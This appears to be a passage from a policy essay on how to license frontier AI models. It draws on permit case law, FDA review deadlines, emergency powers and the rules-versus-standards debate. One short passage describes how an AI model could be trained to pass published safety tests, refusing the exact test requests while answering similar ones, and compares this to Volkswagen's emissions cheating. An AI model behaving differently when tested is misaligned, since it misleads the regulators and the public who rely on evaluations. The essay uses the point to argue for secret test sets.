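The Chicago Park District required a permit for any event with more than 50 people. It granted some permits for rallies in favor of legalizing marijuana and denied others, and the organizers argued that the district should have to go to court each time it refused one. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone said at an event and applied equally to picnics and soccer games.

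The ordinance listed 13 grounds for refusal, such as an incomplete application or unpaid damage from an earlier event. Officials had 14 days to decide and could extend the deadline once, to 28 days. They had to explain a refusal in writing and, where feasible, suggest how to fix the problem.

The organizers also objected that because officials "may" refuse a permit on these grounds, they could choose to overlook a friend's missing paperwork. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that courts could deal with favoritism when a pattern appeared. He thought that forbidding all exceptions would shut out harmless groups over technicalities. That answer is sensible for a busy park system, but a pattern might take years to appear in an office that licensed twenty AI models a year.

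One of the 13 grounds, an "unreasonable danger" to health or safety, requires judgment to apply. The justices accepted it as part of a reasonably specific list. For AI models, though, this ground would matter most, and nearly every dispute would be about what counted as unreasonable.

### Why the Ninth Circuit treated gun permits differently

In *Young v. State of Hawaii* (2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected George Young's prior-restraint argument, joining other federal appeals courts in holding that this free-speech doctrine doesn't cover gun-licensing laws. The majority also saw no constitutional right to open carry, which left Young in roughly the milk seller's position. The judges called his complaint about Hawaii's appeal procedure premature because he had sued without first asking for a state hearing, whereas the newspaper in Lakewood had been free to sue without even applying for a permit.

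A film censor or mayor can use permits to suppress one side of a political argument, while a police chief who refuses almost every private applicant is not choosing among opinions. But Brennan's worry about telling honest refusals from biased ones applies just as well to gun permits. Los Angeles licensed a judge and refused a man who carried large amounts of cash, and without a firm standard it was hard to prove why it had treated them differently.

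The Supreme Court sent Young's case back to the Ninth Circuit in 2022. Dissenting in *George Young, Jr. v. State of Hawaii*, Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain complained that his colleagues declined to reconsider the question themselves. By then the justices had extended the requirement of definite standards to gun law, but not the rule that an official must go to court to refuse a permit.

An older American method came closer to that rule. Under an 1836 Massachusetts law, people did not need advance permission to carry a pistol, but anyone with good cause to fear an injury or a breach of the peace could complain to a magistrate. The magistrate could then make the carrier post a bond, unless the carrier had reason to fear an attack himself. In effect, this let a judge block someone from carrying after another person objected. The Ninth Circuit majority thought the prospect of a complaint must have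 severely discouraged people from carrying, while the federal appeals court in Washington had concluded that such laws left everyone with "robust carrying rights."

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

A deadline is the obvious remedy for a queue like the one in Los Angeles County. Some of the best evidence of its possible drawbacks comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in exchange for faster reviews. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA promised to decide 90 percent of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs. No law forced the agency to meet these goals, but company fees paid for about half of its new-drug reviews.

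In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, who had earlier modeled the cautious drug regulator, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn that compared drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

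The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that the study had missed "four or five" black box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported his new figures that July:

| Drugs approved from 1993 to 2005 | Number | Share with a severe safety problem | Approximate number with a problem |
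|---|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline | 88 | 15% | 13 |
| At other times | 226 | 5% | 11 |

The risk was now three times as high near a deadline, down from almost five times. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. But reviewers may have needed all the available time for drugs that were riskier to begin with, and those drugs would have caused more trouble even without a deadline.

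*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more years of data. It found that approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then again had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviewers had cut short the final discussions, where they normally work out warnings and plans for managing a drug's risks.

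Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this as well in *Time Enough for Safety*, writing that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences among the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant." Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the first study, was defending his own agency's record, as Carpenter was defending his own research. The objection is still serious, and the FDA evidence alone doesn't establish that deadlines made drugs less safe.

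The timing of drug approvals makes the rushing explanation more plausible. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods later had more serious side effects, including deaths. The approval date doesn't itself make a drug riskier, although regulators might clear their more doubtful cases in these periods. The study suggests that abolishing official deadlines wouldn't end the rush, since people set themselves informal ones. A Cato Institute brief by the same researchers proposed spreading approvals more evenly, or sending some drugs from busy periods through a second review.

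Carpenter and his co-authors explained why an agency might accept this trade. Everyone can see a missed deadline at once, and Congress can punish it by cutting the budget, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. They also conceded that deadlines could do more good than harm. Reviews became 14 months shorter on average, which matters to someone waiting for an effective drug.

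### When the deadline passes

A deadline has little force unless applications are approved automatically when the office misses it, but automatic approval is risky when the office is overloaded. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, and an office that can properly review two AI models in that time receives four in the same week. It can give each model half the review it needs or let two through without any review.

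An official with the power to refuse can also meet a deadline by refusing every applicant whose review is unfinished. Unlike a delay, a refusal at least gives the applicant something to appeal. The *Freedman* rule makes such refusals harder because the official would need to bring some evidence to a judge.

Officials can also delay the start of a deadline. California's 90-day limit for an initial decision on a gun permit begins only when the application is complete, so an office could wait until day 89 to report a missing page, and the 90 days would not yet have begun. A law could prevent this by giving the office five days to list everything missing and treating the application as complete once the applicant supplies those items.

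### Reasons, counts and appeals

Written reasons help when they connect a fact to a listed ground. Leonard Mirabal could contest his refusal in New Jersey because the police relied on his driving record, and a court could ask whether bad driving made him dangerous with a gun. New Jersey put many of its refusals under "public health, safety and welfare," which gives an applicant much less to dispute. Full reasons for refusing an AI model might reveal how to misuse it. Officials could give those reasons to the developer and a judge, and publish only the date and the criterion that the model failed.

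Published counts can reveal a de facto prohibition but may not end it. Hawaii reported years in which no private applicant got a carry license, and its police chiefs kept refusing applications. The counts mattered because Young's lawyers could use them in court. Counts can also mislead. In Los Angeles, 1,210 applications were withdrawn, which kept the number of refusals low. A more useful record would date each application and each later step, and count the times an official informally asked a developer to wait. With only five developers, readers could easily guess which company an entry described, so an agency might have to delay publication.

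An appeal is most useful if the person who hears it had no part in the refusal. Hawaii's police chiefs have overturned some refusals by their own departments, so even an internal appeal can correct mistakes. An internal appeal is less promising when the chief made the original decision. Even an independent appeal can fail if it takes too long, as in Maryland, or if the judge accepts any plausible explanation from the agency. In the Lakewood case, Brennan wrote that even fast judicial review cannot replace standards, because a judge needs them to evaluate the decision.

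### Emergency powers that expire

If a restriction has an expiry date, it ends when the official does nothing, instead of staying in place. But if renewing it takes only a signature, it may last for decades.

The law behind US export controls, for example, lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force, and he and his successors renewed it every year until Congress passed a replacement law in 2018. Howard Lutnick cited that 2018 law in his letter to Anthropic. There were good reasons to keep some export controls during those 17 years, and Congress could have acted sooner. Still, the emergency's yearly expiry did little to make anyone reconsider whether there was one.

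Congress can vote to end a national emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did twice in 2019 to preserve the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, while the president can renew the emergency without anyone's agreement.

An expiry date constrains officials more if renewing an order requires new evidence and the consent of someone other than the official who issued it. A limit on the order's total length, including renewals, constrains them further. An official could still let one order lapse and issue another for a slightly different reason, unless the law counted both toward the same limit. A firm limit can also end an order that should continue because the model is still as dangerous as when the order was issued.

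### The case for leaving officials some discretion

In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued that governments could not run on rules alone and should try to remove only unnecessary discretion. He wrote that rules could confine the rest by setting outer limits, open procedures such as publishing policies and reasons could structure it, and a second person could check the result. He criticized the federal parole board, which decided how long people stayed in prison but did not explain why it refused parole.

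Davis wanted agencies to begin with cases and turn what they learned into rules as early as they could. He did not expect legislatures to write all the rules in advance. This approach would suit AI, since lawmakers writing in 2024 might well have overlooked the software-hacking skills that worried them in 2026. Davis also warned that an official who can be lenient can discriminate by choosing whom to spare. The Commerce Department's list of organizations that could use Mythos 5 was a form of leniency, and outsiders did not know why a company was missing from it.

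In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the effort that each kind of law requires. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, leaves most of that work until afterward. Rules therefore take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to apply, because officials and applicants have to work out what a standard means in each case.

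A simplified version of his argument fits in one line. Let *R* and *S* be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, *r* and *s* the costs of applying them once, and *n* the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when

*n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*)

Suppose a rule takes 2,000 hours to write and 20 per case to apply, while a standard takes 200 hours to write and 110 per case to apply. After 20 cases, the rule takes less total time. Los Angeles County, with about thirteen new gun-permit applications per working day, would pass 20 cases on the second day. An office that licensed twenty frontier models a year would take the whole year to reach 20, and by then the rule might be out of date.

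By this measure, the case for discretion is much stronger for frontier AI than for gun permits. But the measure includes only hours of work and leaves out favoritism. The harm from a single biased decision about a frontier model could easily outweigh a few thousand hours of drafting.

Publishing a test also makes it easier to cheat on. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI developer could train its model on the published questions, or teach it to refuse those exact requests but answer similar ones. Test questions about weapons might also help an attacker.

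These are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but not the passing score. Drivers know how many mistakes they may make on a written driving test without seeing the questions beforehand. A developer could likewise know that its model must complete no more than a tenth of a secret set of tasks. Secrecy makes it easier for officials to give a company they dislike a test that is harder to pass. They could reduce that risk by finalizing the tasks before they know whose model they will test, and by letting a judge with a security clearance inspect them.

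### One model under two laws

Suppose a developer applies on March 1 to release a new model through a chatbot. Under the first of two hypothetical laws, an official may approve a release if it is "in the public interest," and the official has no deadline for deciding.

The second law lists three grounds for refusal: the model completes more than 10 percent of a secret set of tasks related to biological weapons, it breaks into a simulated power company's network, or its developer has no tested way to shut off access. The official has 30 days to issue a license or ask a court for an order blocking the release. The court must grant the order if it finds that at least one of the three grounds more likely than not applies. It has 14 days to rule, and the developer must wait during that time. If the official or the court misses its deadline, the developer may release the model.

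| Situation | Public-interest law | Listed-criteria law |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes every test | Approval tomorrow, or never | Release by March 31 |
| The model clearly fails the weapons test | Immediate refusal | Court order by April 14 |
| The official dislikes the developer | Indefinite delay without a reason | The official needs evidence, but can argue that the application was incomplete |
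| Testers find a serious danger that isn't on the list | Refusal | Release |
| The office has staff for only half the tests | The developer waits | Release after half the tests |
| The test results are inconclusive | Refusal or delay, if the official is cautious | Probably release |

The public-interest law works well with an able, fair-minded official and enough staff. It handles the unlisted danger better than the other law does. But neither the developer nor anyone checking later can tell whether the official is able and fair-minded.

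The listed-criteria law gives the developer more protection on paper. Its 30 days are well short of the 50 to 57 that the Supreme Court rejected for films, although no decision has approved 30 for AI. The law still depends on an office that cooperates, and California's unused open-carry license shows that "shall issue" is not enough. A judge would also have to evaluate evidence about biological weapons in two weeks. Brennan trusted judges to protect speech better than censors would, but that doesn't mean they would understand the biology better than the government's scientists.

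Inconclusive tests are the hardest case. Suppose the model completes four of 40 weapons tasks, or 10 percent. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 percent. Under the public-interest law, an official can refuse because the developer hasn't shown that the model is safe. Under the other law, the official would have trouble showing that the true rate is over the limit, so the developer would probably win. The outcomes differ because only the public-interest law puts the burden of proof on the developer.

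Which result is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If wrongly releasing a model would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one, blocking is better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. A court that asks whether danger is more likely than not won't block the model until that chance passes 50 percent. Legislators could tell the court to act on a lower probability. That would block more of the dangerous models, but also more of the harmless ones, and it would make it easier for an official with a grudge to win.

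More testing can settle some of these cases. The law could allow one extension, as Chicago does for park permits, for a specified set of further tests. If the model completed 60 of 400 tasks, the plausible range would narrow to between 12 and 19 percent, and the official would have a strong case. If it completed 40 of 400, the range would be 7 to 13 percent, and the question would still be open.

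The law therefore needs a default for results that stay inconclusive. It could let the developer offer the model through its own chatbot but not publish the weights until there is better evidence.
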